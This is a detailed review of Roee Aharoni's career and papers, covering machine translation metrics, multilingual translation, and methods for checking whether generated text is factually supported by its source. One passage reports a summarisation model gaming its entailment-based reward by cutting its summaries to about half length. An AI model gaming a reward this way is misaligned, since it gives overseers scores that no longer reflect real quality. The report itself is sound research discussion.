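# Roee Aharoni: from machine translation at Bar-Ilan University to factuality research at Google

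## Career, positions and collaborators

Roee Aharoni is a research scientist at Google in Tel Aviv. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with programs that read and write human language. He started out researching machine translation at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan. Most of his papers since 2021 deal with factuality, which covers whether a language model's text is true and whether its source documents support it.

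Language models can write fluent sentences without having grounds for them, so readers can't judge a summary or an answer by how it sounds. Aharoni and his co-authors have worked on other ways to check factual accuracy and on measuring how well those checks work. More recently, they have worked on experiments that look for the causes of factual errors.

### Basic terms

Suppose a program summarises a news article that reports only that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. A summary that gives the year as 1952 is false. A summary that gives the date as 19 March 1932 is true, but the article doesn't support the day or month. If the article had misprinted the year as 1923, a summary that repeated 1923 would be false but fully supported by the article.

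Researchers use the word *hallucination* for both unsupported text and false text, and Aharoni's work includes both uses. The abstract of Aharoni's 2021 seminar talk, *Measuring Factuality in Text Generation*, uses it for text that is inconsistent with the model's input. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) uses it for factually incorrect answers. That paper is listed on Aharoni's page in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

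A text has *factual consistency* with its source if the source supports every claim in it, so the summary that copies the misprint passes and the one with the exact date fails. *Attribution* means tying a statement to an identified source that supports it. The exact date would meet this standard if the program also cited an encyclopedia entry that gives it.

*Natural language inference* (NLI), also called textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The article about the bridge entails that the bridge opened in the 1930s, contradicts the claim that it opened in 1952, and neither entails nor contradicts the claim that it opened on 19 March. A program that makes these judgements is an obvious candidate for checking factual consistency, because the source should entail every claim in a consistent summary.

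If a model adds "19 March" when the date isn't in the article, it has probably drawn on its *parametric knowledge*, the facts stored in its numerical weights during training. Facts in the text a user supplies are *contextual knowledge*. Ella Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues distinguished the two in *DisentQA* (2023) because an answer alone does not show which it came from.

*Neural machine translation* is translation by a neural network trained on pairs of sentences that have the same meaning in two languages. *BLEU*, a widely used score for such systems, counts the word sequences that a machine's output shares with a human reference translation. Higher scores are better. BLEU takes little computation, but *KoBE* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2020) lists several weaknesses, including that a translation loses points for using a synonym.

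*Meta-evaluation* tests how well an automatic metric agrees with human judgements. Researchers usually collect human ratings of several systems' output, run the metric on the same output, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means perfect agreement. The same metric can be more reliable in one setting than in another. For translation into English from seven languages, Gekhman and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.834 (Gujarati) to 0.982 (Finnish).

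### From Bar-Ilan to Google

Aharoni's first paper, written with Moshe Koppel and Yoav Goldberg and published in 2014, was on automatically detecting machine-translated text, according to *Roee Aharoni*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. Goldberg is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to his home page, *Yoav Goldberg*. Aharoni did his doctoral research with Goldberg, and they published six more papers together between 2016 and 2020. A poster for one of these, *Morphological Inflection Generation with Hard Monotonic Attention* by Aharoni and Goldberg, places both in the university's NLP lab. As of July 2024, dblp had no entry for a doctoral thesis, so this account of those years relies on the papers.

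Aharoni's first documented link with Google is an internship at Google AI, mentioned in a footnote to *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Aharoni, Johnson and Firat, 2019). For that paper, which was written up from work done during the internship, the three trained a single model to translate between English and 102 other languages. The title page lists Aharoni at Bar-Ilan and Melvin Johnson and Orhan Firat at Google AI in California. The three released a second paper the same month as the first, with three other authors, on translation between language pairs absent from a model's training data. One of those three, Wolfgang Macherey, later co-authored KoBE.

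In their last paper together, *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Aharoni and Goldberg thank Wei Wang for early discussions that inspired the work, held during an internship "in Google Translate". This was probably the same internship, since the 2019 paper also thanks the Google Translate team.

In April 2020, a paper by Aharoni and Goldberg gave Bar-Ilan as Aharoni's only affiliation. In August, *Real-Time Sign Language Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (Moryossef, Tsochantaridis and colleagues, 2020) listed him at Google with a company e-mail address, as did KoBE in September. He therefore probably took up his permanent post at Google between April and August 2020.

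That is inferred from affiliation lines, which are imperfect evidence. Researchers often list the institution where they did the work even if they have since left it, so Aharoni may have started the job before the April paper appeared. A Google affiliation doesn't prove a permanent post either, since Amit Moryossef, the first author of the August paper, is listed there under both Google and Bar-Ilan. Bochman (2021), in the lecture notes *Machine Translation Course 2020*, reports that Aharoni taught a course on neural machine translation at Bar-Ilan in 2020. The report is second-hand, but it would fit a year of transition.

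The sign language paper stands somewhat apart from the rest of his work. Videoconferencing software displays whoever is making sound, so signers have trouble getting the floor. Moryossef and colleagues, with Aharoni as third of five authors, built a system that tracks points on the body, measures how far each one moves between video frames, and uses a small neural network to label each frame as signing or not signing based on those movements. On recorded conversations in German Sign Language, it was between 87.8% and 91.5% accurate, depending on which body points it used. The team also built a browser demonstration that plays a 20-kilohertz tone, too high for people to hear, whenever the user signs, which made Google Meet, Zoom and Slack treat the signer as the person speaking.

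Aharoni has rarely been first author since about the time he moved to Google. The Anthology and dblp together list ten papers up to April 2020, and he is first author of seven. They list 26 after that, including eleven from 2023, and he is first author of one, *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (2023). In NLP the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, while a later position can mean anything from supervising a project to running one of its experiments. It is therefore hard to tell from outside how much Aharoni contributed to a given result from his Google years.

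Some of Aharoni's later papers have little to do with factuality. In *Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Hebrew NLP* (2023), Matan Eyal, Hila Noga, Aharoni and two colleagues argued that models that generate text suit Hebrew better than the encoder-only models then in use. Hebrew combines several grammatical units in one word, and a generative model can write them out separately without a special component. Using mT5, an existing multilingual model, they improved on the published results for every Hebrew benchmark then available. That year Aharoni and five others also edited the proceedings of a workshop on dialogue systems that draw their answers from documents.

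Aharoni is a Research Scientist at Google Tel Aviv, according to his Google Research profile. The work listed there includes a test of whether language models can discover the rules of a hidden finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and either accepts or rejects it. The model can test whether the machine accepts a particular string, or submit a complete automaton to check whether it is correct. Performance fell sharply as the automata grew. Reasoning models did much better than other models, but all of them were far less reliable and efficient than the classic algorithms for the task.

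### Regular co-authors

Seven people account for much of the joint work. The table counts distinct papers, so a preprint and its published version count once.

| Co-author | Joint papers | Years | Main joint subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Herzig | 12 | 2022–2025 | Factual consistency and attribution |
| Idan Szpektor | 11 | 2021–2026 | Factual consistency of summaries and dialogue |
| Yoav Goldberg | 7 | 2014–2020 | Machine translation and the generation of words and sentences |
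| Or Honovich | 6 | 2021–2025 | Metrics for factual consistency |
| Gal Yona | 5 | 2023–2025 | What models know and how they express doubt |
| Mor Geva | 4 | 2023–2024 | Checking chains of reasoning; precision and doubt in answers |
| Zorik Gekhman | 4 | 2020–2026 | Translation metrics, then the causes of factual errors |

These figures differ from the ACL Anthology's tallies for two reasons. The Anthology counts *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of factual consistency metrics, twice because it appeared at a workshop and at a conference. It also leaves out papers published elsewhere, such as a 2023 paper with Herzig and Szpektor on whether images match their captions. With both corrections, Herzig's count rises from 10 to 12 and Yona's from 4 to 5. Szpektor's stays at 11 and Honovich's at 6, since each loses one paper and gains another. All the counts are minimums, because at least two papers listed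 by Google Research, the one on hidden automata and one on conflicts between retrieved sources, appear in neither bibliography.

Goldberg's row ends in 2020, the year Gekhman's begins. Gekhman and Aharoni both listed Google Research as an affiliation on KoBE, and Gekhman later did a doctorate at the Technion in Haifa under Roi Reichart. In a thesis seminar there in July, *Understanding Hallucinations in LLMs Through Hypothesis-Driven Research*, Gekhman (2026) used three papers as case studies in designing a controlled experiment. Aharoni co-wrote two of them, the 2024 paper on fine-tuning and *Thinking to Recall* (2026). His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also lists *Thinking to Recall* (Hugging Face, *Roee Aharoni*).

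### Talks and public statements

Aharoni spoke on 28 October 2021 in the seminar series of Cambridge University's Language Technology Lab. According to the abstract of his talk, text generators produce fluent and informative-looking output that often conflicts with their input, which makes it "hard to deploy such models in real-world applications".

He presented two remedies, KoBE and Q². KoBE scores a translation by checking how many of the people, places and other named things in the original sentence reappear in the translation. Q², a metric from a 2021 paper by Honovich, Aharoni and others, uses generated questions and their answers to check a chatbot's reply against its source document. Both compare a model's output with its input, and neither needs a human-written reference answer. The pairing suggests that his later work on factuality grew at least partly out of the problem of scoring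 translations.

Aharoni's GitHub profile has code for four of the papers he wrote with Goldberg and a short script that uses the language model BERT to "generate the sciences of the future". Neither the abstract of the Cambridge talk nor his profiles at Google, GitHub and Hugging Face contain a view on AI risk, safety or governance.

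## Research on machine translation, 2014 to 2020

Aharoni's translation research predates the field's move to general-purpose language models. When he began, the leading systems assembled translations from phrases, using statistics from large collections of translated text. By 2017 neural networks had overtaken them. For the 2026 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, Wu, Troshin and colleagues prompted general-purpose language models for several versions of each passage and used language models to pick the best (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026).

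### Detecting machine translation

Poor machine translation is easy to recognise, and Aharoni, Koppel and Goldberg (2014) used this to grade translation systems in *Automatic Detection of Machine Translated Text and Translation Quality Estimation*. They trained a classifier to label single English sentences as human- or machine-made. Its only inputs were which of 467 function words (such as "the" and "of") and which short sequences of parts of speech each sentence contained, so it couldn't rely on subject matter.

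The three researchers translated French records of the Canadian parliament with seven systems. For each system, they mixed 20,000 of its sentences with 20,000 human sentences from the same records, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 63% of the time for Google Translate, the best of the seven by BLEU, and 89% for Trident, the worst, whose output included "a direct rope with after 11 septembre". Differences in BLEU accounted for about 95% of the variation in accuracy between systems.

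A developer could therefore estimate a system's quality from how often the classifier detects its output, without any reference translations. The evidence that this matches human ratings is weaker. Across 13 systems from the 2013 WMT competition, detection accuracy accounted for 77% of the variation in ratings when the human sentences were reference translations, but only 56% when they were unrelated text, as they would be in the method's intended use. One system that used syntactic rules was hard to detect even though people rated it poorly. Switching to features from parse trees raised the 56% to 83%, but Aharoni and colleagues chose those features after noticing the problem and tested them on the same 13 systems.

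### Word inflection and syntax trees

Aharoni's next papers with Goldberg used linguistics to help neural networks. One, first posted in November 2016, is about inflection. For example, given the German word *hart* ("hard") and a description of the form wanted, the program has to produce *härtestem* ("hardest", in one of its case forms).

Neural networks for this task usually turned each input letter into a vector and, before writing each output letter, took a weighted average of all those vectors, a method called *soft attention*. Aharoni and Goldberg replaced it with what they call *hard monotonic attention*, in which a pointer rests on one input letter at a time. At each step the network either writes a letter or moves the pointer forward by one, and it can never move back. To turn *legte* into *lege*, it writes *l*, *e* and *g*, stepping forward after each, then steps past the *t* without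 writing anything and writes the final *e*. A separate program matches up the letters of each training pair beforehand, so the network only has to learn to imitate the right sequence of moves.

The restriction helped most when there was little data. With 500 training examples for each type of German inflection, the pointer model got 89.4% of words right, against 87.0% for soft attention and 88.3% for the best earlier system, which wasn't neural. It also had the best average on a much larger dataset from Wiktionary. On a third dataset, covering ten languages, soft attention scored 96.3% and the pointer model 95.6%, with the pointer model ahead only in Russian, German and Spanish. Aharoni and Goldberg explain that those three languages mostly add endings and change letters within the stem. In languages such as Turkish and Finnish, the vowels of an ending depend on vowels earlier in the word,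 so a model that can use the whole word at once has an advantage.

In the other paper, *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Aharoni and Goldberg trained a network to produce each translation as a syntax tree written as text. For *Jane hatte eine Katze*, the output is roughly (S (NP Jane) (VP had (NP a cat)) .), where the brackets mark the sentence, its noun phrases and its verb phrase. Deleting the brackets and their labels leaves an ordinary translation. The network's design stays almost the same because a standard parser adds the brackets to the English half of the training data.

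With 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs, the brackets made almost no difference on one test set (27.36 BLEU against 27.33) and added about a point on another (32.13 against 31.19). With much smaller training sets, they helped for German, Russian and Czech by up to two points. The tree model also reordered words more, which German–English translation often requires. Human judges compared 500 pairs of translations and preferred the tree model's in 186 cases and the ordinary model's in 154. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in ten.

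### One model for 103 languages

In 2019, machine translation systems usually used a separate model for each pair of languages, and earlier multilingual models mostly handled seven languages or fewer. Aharoni, then an intern at Google, worked with colleagues to test how many languages a single model could handle. Their largest model had about 474 million parameters and translated between English and 102 other languages, for a total of 204 translation directions. Every input sentence began with a token that specified the target language.

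They began with a smaller public collection of translated TED talks in 59 languages, with 3,300 to 214,000 sentence pairs for each language paired with English. They trained three models on this collection, each with about 93 million parameters. The *many-to-one* model translated only into English, the *one-to-many* model only out of English, and the *many-to-many* model in both directions. The table gives average BLEU scores for these models and, in the last row, for the larger models trained on 103 languages.

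| Training data and direction | Languages tested | One-way model | Many-to-many model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks, into English | 4 with little data | 21.23 | 23.67 |
| TED talks, into English | 4 with more data | 29.35 | 32.40 |
| TED talks, out of English | 4 with little data | 16.72 | 14.19 |
| TED talks, out of English | 4 with more data | 27.68 | 24.90 |
| 103-language set, into English | 10 | 31.01 | 29.97 |

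The first row surprised the researchers. Both models had the same capacity and the same data for translating into English, but the many-to-many model did better despite having to learn 58 additional tasks. Their explanation is that the talks are the same in every language, so the same English sentences recur as the correct answer and a model that writes only English can memorise them. Having to write 58 other languages seems to have discouraged memorisation. The training curves fit this explanation. As training went on, the many-to-one model got worse on held-out sentences and scored far lower on them than on the training sentences, while the many-to-many model kept improving.

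The many-to-many model did worse than the one-to-many model when translating out of English. The paper suggests that this was because English was the target in 58 of the 116 training directions, which left less of the model's capacity for each of the other languages. The many-to-many model still beat separate two-language models in all eight languages tested.

The researchers then built an in-house dataset with up to a million sentence pairs per language, in which the languages didn't share English sentences. This time the many-to-one model scored higher, by 31.01 to 29.97. Aharoni and colleagues take this reversal as confirmation that memorisation had caused the earlier result. The reversal supports their explanation, but the new experiment also had more languages, far more data and a model five times larger, so it can't isolate the effect of the repeated sentences.

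German was an exception to the reversal. The many-to-one model scored 35.05 when translating from German, two points below the many-to-many model. Its German score swung widely during training, and another version, saved when that score was higher, reached 38.07. The team had picked the version that did best across all languages together, so a language whose score peaked at a different time could lose three points.

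On average, the multilingual models beat separate two-language models by more than two points in each direction. The cap of a million sentence pairs probably exaggerated their advantage, because according to the paper, real systems train on much more data per language pair, and extra data would help a two-language model too.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size also lowered average BLEU on the same eight directions, from 26.14 with five languages to 23.41 with 103, and longer training didn't close the gap. But more languages helped with *zero-shot* translation, which is translation between two languages that were each paired only with English in the training data. From Ukrainian to Russian, BLEU rose from 3.02 with five languages to 20.23 with 50, then slipped to 18.49 with 103. Between Arabic and French, which are far less alike, it never reached 6.

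### Problems with test data

Memorisation hurt the model's test scores in the TED experiments, but it can also inflate scores if the test repeats material from the training data. In *Split and Rephrase*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2018) found this problem in a benchmark for breaking a long sentence into several short ones that together say the same thing. A standard neural model scored 77.5 BLEU, compared with 48.9 for the best earlier system working from the same input.

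Reading the output showed that many of the short sentences were true but had no basis in the long one. Aharoni and Goldberg then gave the model only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, and it wrote that Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot. Both statements are correct, but neither is in the input. The paper calls such facts "hallucinated", in quotation marks. In the terms introduced earlier, the model was writing from parametric knowledge when it should have used only the context.

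It could do this because about 90% of the distinct short sentences in the validation and test sets were also in the training set. Counting repeated sentences, the figure was over 99%. Aharoni and Goldberg divided the data again so that no fact appeared in more than one part, and the standard models' scores fell to between 5 and 7 BLEU. Letting the model copy words from the input raised the best score to 24.97.

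That is still a poor result, and the paper's figures also give reason to doubt BLEU as a measure for this task, because returning the long sentence unchanged scores 55.66. New data splits didn't settle the matter either. *Small but Mighty* (2020) judged the benchmark's widely used test set unsuitable because a program with three hand-written rules did slightly better on it than the best neural model.

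Two years later, Aharoni and Goldberg found similar overlap in a popular German–English benchmark. The benchmark covers five *domains*, or kinds of text: medical documents, European Union law, software manuals, film subtitles and the Koran. They removed the overlap and the duplicates, which cut the Koran section from 533,128 sentence pairs to 17,982.

A translation system can do well in one domain and badly in another. A model trained only on the medical text scored 56.5 BLEU on medical sentences and 1.9 on the Koran. Researchers usually define a domain by where a text came from, but Aharoni and Goldberg proposed defining it by a language model's internal representations. They ran 2,000 English sentences from each domain through several language models, averaged the word vectors each model computed for a sentence, and used a standard algorithm to group the results without any labels. They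 then named each group after its most common source. With five groups, the best model put 87.7% of sentences in a group named after their true source. With 15 groups, the best result was 89.9%, though this measure tends to rise with the number of groups.

Some of the "errors" look reasonable. For example, a subtitle that mentions a virus went into the medical group. This supports the paper's argument that the source of a text is a crude guide to its domain. It also makes the 87.7% score hard to interpret, because the score measures agreement with labels based on source.

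In practice, this is useful for choosing training data. Given 2,000 sample sentences from a domain, a fine-tuned language model selected 500,000 relevant sentence pairs from about 1.5 million. Translation systems trained on data selected this way averaged 41.26 BLEU, slightly more than the 40.88 for an established selection method from 2010. Systems trained on all the data averaged 40.22.

### KoBE: scoring a translation against its source

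Nearly all of these results are BLEU scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) note that repeated studies have found that BLEU and similar metrics agree poorly with human judgements. For most languages, they ranked systems using both trained metrics and language-model judges, some of which need no reference translation. KoBE, on which Aharoni was second of five authors, was an earlier attempt to evaluate translations without references.

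The named things that KoBE counts, called *entities*, are those with an entry in Google's Knowledge Graph, a large multilingual database. Software finds the entities in the source sentence and in the translation and links each to its entry. "Köln" in a German sentence and "Cologne" in the English one should lead to the same entry, and so count as a match. The basic score is recall:

recall = matched entities ÷ entities in the source

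If the source sentences of a test set mention 100 entities and 80 of them reappear in the translations, recall is 0.8. A system could raise its recall by adding extra names to its output, so if the translations contain at least twice as many entities as the source, the formula multiplies recall by a penalty of e^(1 − c/2s), where *c* is the number of entities in the translations and *s* is the number in the source.

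Gekhman and colleagues tested KoBE on 18 language pairs from the 2019 WMT competition. Among metrics that used no reference translations, it correlated best with human judgements on nine pairs, the most of any metric. On four pairs it also correlated better than BLEU, which uses references.

KoBE's nine wins are less impressive than they sound, because four were against only one other metric and the win on English to Chinese came with a correlation of just 0.216. On some other language pairs its scores correlated negatively with human judgments, for example at −0.785 from French to German. According to the paper, the software KoBE uses to recognise entities works best in English. If the software misses a name in a German translation, KoBE counts that name as lost. This would explain why the metric did better on translations into English than out of it.

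KoBE resembles a test of factual support in that it checks whether a text and its source are about the same things. This comparison is an interpretation, since the paper presents KoBE only as a measure of translation quality, though Aharoni did include it in his 2021 talk on factuality. The resemblance is also partial, because KoBE measures how much of the source is preserved in the output, while factual consistency requires that everything in the output come from the source. A translation that keeps every name and adds an invented person can still receive a full score.

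The team also tried the opposite measure, the share of entities in the translation that also appear in the source. On most language pairs it matched human judgements less well, because it gave higher scores to systems that produced few entities, and those systems were usually worse. The team suggested trying KoBE's approach on other generated text, including summaries.

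## Measuring whether a text is supported by its source

A text can keep every name that KoBE checks for and still get a fact wrong. *TRUE* (2022) gives an example from a news report that Phyllis Schlafly, a leading American conservative, had died at home in Missouri aged 92. A summarisation program wrote, "US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at the age of 87."

Suppose the human reference summary is the same sentence with the right age. The false summary then shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference. A correct summary such as "An American conservative campaigner, Phyllis Schlafly, was 92 when she died" shares only five of its 11. A score based on shared words would be much higher for the false summary, because the age counts as only one word of the 12.

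### Checking a text with questions

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, built a metric that compares facts instead of wording. Aharoni was third of six authors. They designed Q² for chatbots that base their replies on a given passage, but the steps are the same for a summary. For the Schlafly example, they would go roughly like this:

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the summary, including "Phyllis Schlafly" and the age, 87.
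2. A language model writes a question for each phrase, such as "At what age did Phyllis Schlafly die?"
3. A second model answers each question from the summary. If the answer isn't the original phrase, Q² discards the question as faulty.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the news report. Here it should find "92". If it finds no answer, the question scores 0.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise an NLI model judges whether the report's answer entails the summary's answer, which scores 1, or contradicts it, which scores 0. If it does neither, the score depends on how many words the answers share. Since 92 contradicts 87, this question scores 0.
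6. Q² averages the scores. If the only other question was "Who has died?", which scores 1, the summary gets 0.5.

The NLI step allows "LA" to match "Los Angeles". The questions also help a reader see why a text scored badly. Some questions are unsuitable, though. When a chatbot wrote that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue, Q² generated the question "What is purple?" and expected the answer "my favorite color". The answer found in the source was different, so a faithful reply got a lower score.

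Three of the authors labelled 1,088 chatbot replies by hand to test the metric. With a cutoff of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, against 65.3% for an NLI model that judged each reply as a whole. The team also simulated chatbots of varying quality by mixing the replies so that between 5% and 25% were inconsistent. Q² then had an average correlation of 0.98 with the human judgements, compared with 0.31 for BLEU and 0.88 for a count of the words that a reply shared with its source. Ranking whole systems is evidently much easier than judging a single reply, so a high correlation across systems is weak evidence that a metric can be trusted on any one text.

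### Comparing the metrics

*TRUE*, with Honovich as first author and Aharoni as second, therefore tested metrics example by example. Researchers had usually tested each new metric on one task, with their own data and labels. Honovich, Aharoni and their co-authors converted 11 existing datasets to a single format: five of summaries, three of chatbot replies, two of claims for fact-checking and one of paraphrases. The datasets contain about 105,000 examples in total. Each example has a text, its source and a yes-or-no label, based on human judgements, for whether the text is consistent with the source.

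The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. The values here are multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The table shows the leading metrics and two weaker ones. The averages exclude the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's training data overlapped with them.

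| Metric | How it works | Average, nine datasets | News summaries (QAGS-XSum) | Chatbot replies (DialFact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Averages the next three | 86.0 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| ANLI | NLI on the whole text | 81.5 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| SummaC | NLI, sentence by sentence | 81.4 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| Q² | Questions and answers | 80.7 | 70.9 | 86.1 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the text under a language model | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.6 |
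| F1 | Words shared with the source | 63.8 | 51.1 | 72.3 |

The three leaders had almost the same average score but different strengths. ANLI did much better than Q² on the news summaries and much worse on the chatbot replies. Averaging the three leaders' scores added 4.5 points to the best single result. When the combination was right and at least one of the three was wrong, usually only one was wrong.

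*TRUE* concludes that large NLI models and question-based methods are both strong. Of the two question-based methods tested, only Q² supports that conclusion. QuestEval averaged 71.4, no better than general measures of similarity. Some of the advantage of Q² and ANLI may also come from model size. The researchers rebuilt Q² with models of 11 billion parameters, the same size as ANLI's, and ANLI's average fell to 76.8 with a smaller model.

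Errors in the human labels also limited the evaluation. The researchers examined 80 examples where all three leading metrics disagreed with the human label and found that the label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 labels were wrong, so even a perfect metric would score below 100. The metrics also made real mistakes. All three accepted a reply that called "philately" a French word, although the source described it as the English version of a French word. They did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words.

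### Training a checker on a model's labels

NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, so models trained on them are poorly prepared to check a summary against a long article. Earlier researchers had made more suitable training data by altering human-written summaries, for example by swapping names. In *TrueTeacher* (2023), Gekhman, Herzig, Aharoni and two colleagues instead collected errors that summarisation programs make on their own.

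They trained five sizes of the language model T5 to summarise news and ran all five on the same articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, producing about 1.4 million examples. The team added these to existing NLI data and used the combined set to train a smaller student model with 11 billion parameters.

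On the five summary datasets in *TRUE*, the student averaged 87.8, compared with 84.9 for the teacher and 82.7 for the same small model without the new examples. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the student benefited from specialising in one task and from training on the kind of text used in the test. The individual scores fit the second explanation, since the student beat its teacher by more than four points on the two datasets built only from CNN and Daily Mail articles, but by about two points or less on the two built only from BBC articles.

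People had labelled the test data, so the student's win reflects agreement with human judgments, not just with another model. The training labels are less certain. Ten NLP researchers checked 100 of them and judged 89 correct, but 10 of the 11 errors were summaries that the teacher had wrongly labelled "consistent". The sample had equal numbers of both labels, whereas about two-thirds of the full dataset is labelled "consistent". If each label's error rate is the same there, about 86% of all the labels are correct.

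In a smaller experiment with 100,000 examples, the researchers flipped a random share of the labels, and the student's score fell only from 86.4 to 85.5. But the teacher's mistakes aren't random. It tends to accept unsupported text, and a student could learn to do the same. Checking the student against the teacher can't reveal this bias, so a new kind of text needs new human labels, at least for testing. Gekhman and colleagues also advise rechecking the quality of the labels in each new domain.

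### Correct answers without support

These metrics require a known source. In *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), Bohnet, Tran and 20 colleagues, including Aharoni, defined a task in which a system must also find the source. The system returns an answer and a passage, and human raters judge whether the passage fully supports the answer. They found that an NLI model from *TRUE* agreed with the raters closely enough to replace them during development.

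In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), Muller, Wieting and colleagues applied this standard to questions in five languages. Aharoni was seventh of nine authors, and the paper lists him as a supporting contributor. The team tested CORA, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages in any language and uses them to write a short answer. Three raters judged whether each passage supported the answer.

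They first looked at answers that exactly matched the reference answer and so were presumably correct. In Japanese, 47% of these had no support in any passage CORA had retrieved. The share was about a third in Bengali and Russian, 20% in Finnish and 7% in Telugu. The Japanese figure is rough because the team had only 146 Japanese questions, and CORA matched the reference on only some of them.

CORA correctly answered "Burmese" when asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, but its passage described the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. Asked whether Karl Marx was a historian, it gave the expected "yes" with a passage about Marxism that didn't settle the question. The first answer may have come partly from knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and the second could have been a lucky guess.

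Conversely, a retrieved passage supported between 19% and 41% of the answers that didn't match the reference. Some of these were correct answers in another form, such as "ten million" for "crore", and others gave a different answer from the reference. Whether an answer is correct and whether it is attributable therefore have to be tested separately.

Attribution isn't entirely objective either. When asked how many "countries" there are in the United States, CORA answered 50. English-speaking raters accepted a passage about the 50 states as support, but Telugu-speaking raters rejected the translated version. Muller and colleagues suspect that the English speakers read the question more loosely because they were familiar with American states.

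A checker can also improve a system's output. When the team used an NLI model to choose which passage to show, the share of answers with a supporting passage rose from 26% to 37% on average. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023), which lists Aharoni fourth of 19 authors, describes a summarisation model trained with an NLI model's score as its reward. Human raters found 56.6% of the new summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%, but the summaries were shorter and often left out details, such as why the police had arrested someone.

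The raters didn't see this as a loss overall, and they more often said the new summaries covered the important points. The smallest model, however, raised its reward by cutting its summaries to about half the normal length.

The NLI model also passed far more summaries than the raters did, 64% before the training and 95% after it. Many of the errors it missed were small additions. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, which was true but wasn't in the article.

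### Finding the unsupported part

A single score for a whole text doesn't show which part is wrong. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024, with Aharoni as eighth of nine authors) introduced REVEAL, a dataset for checking step-by-step reasoning. It contains 1,002 model-written answers, whose 3,360 steps people labeled for logic and for support in Wikipedia. Only 200 of the answers passed at every step. The automatic checkers tested on REVEAL had particular trouble judging whether a step followed from the ones before it.

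*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) divides single sentences into smaller parts. Aharoni was the fifth of eight authors. Their method, QASemConsistency, generates short question-and-answer pairs about each verb or event noun in a text. Each pair expresses one relation, such as who did something or when it happened.

Their main example is a news report about a man in Swansea who had measles when he died. A post-mortem couldn't establish whether measles was the main cause, but a summary said he "died of measles". From this summary, Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?" The question contains the error, so the answer "a man" counts as wrong even though a man did die. QASemConsistency separates "Who died? A man", which the report supports, from "How someone died? From measles", which it doesn't. For 27% of the verbs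 and event nouns in the team's data, the source supported some question-answer pairs but not others.

The small pairs also made human judgements more consistent. On a set of news summaries, agreement between annotators was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.35 in an earlier study of the same kind of summaries, in which people marked unsupported words directly.

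The evidence for the overall score is more mixed. The researchers asked people which of two summaries was more consistent with the source. Across 37 pairs of summaries, these preferences correlated at 0.73 with QASemConsistency and 0.20 with Q². Across 16 pairs of biographies, Q² had the higher correlation, 0.81 to 0.71, but 16 pairs are too few to tell which method is better. The QASemConsistency figures also depend on human labels for each question-and-answer pair. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the labels instead, the correlation on the summaries fell to 0.54.

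Cattan and colleagues also tested existing checkers on the individual pairs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported pairs, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored between 76% and 82%, depending on the type of text. The student model from *TrueTeacher* scored only 57.8% on answers from AI search engines, although its ROC AUC on them was 80.5. It ranked the pairs fairly well, but the standard cutoff of 0.5 didn't suit this data. ROC AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on a cutoff, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose one.

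Finding errors in a text is harder than judging claims that a program has already separated. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could list every unsupported claim in a summary, in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. Aharoni wasn't involved, but the test isn't fully independent of his group's work because Gekhman shared first authorship. The best of the four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B, had an F1 score of 0.67 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports. Newer models have replaced all four, so the result is not a good guide to what the best models can do in late 2026.

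The models often reported omissions as errors, even though they were told to check only what the summary contained. They also accepted true statements that weren't in the source, apparently because the statements matched what the models had learned in training. This is the same kind of mistake as the one about O'Malley's job. Human annotators miss errors too. While preparing the test, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found unsupported claims in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent.

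### When sources disagree

Even perfect detection of unsupported claims wouldn't catch every error if the sources contradict each other. Asked for the release date of season 5 of the television series *Prison Break*, a model wrote that it premiered on 4 April 2017 and that it was released on 30 May 2017, with a citation for each. A search result supported each date, but the second was wrong.

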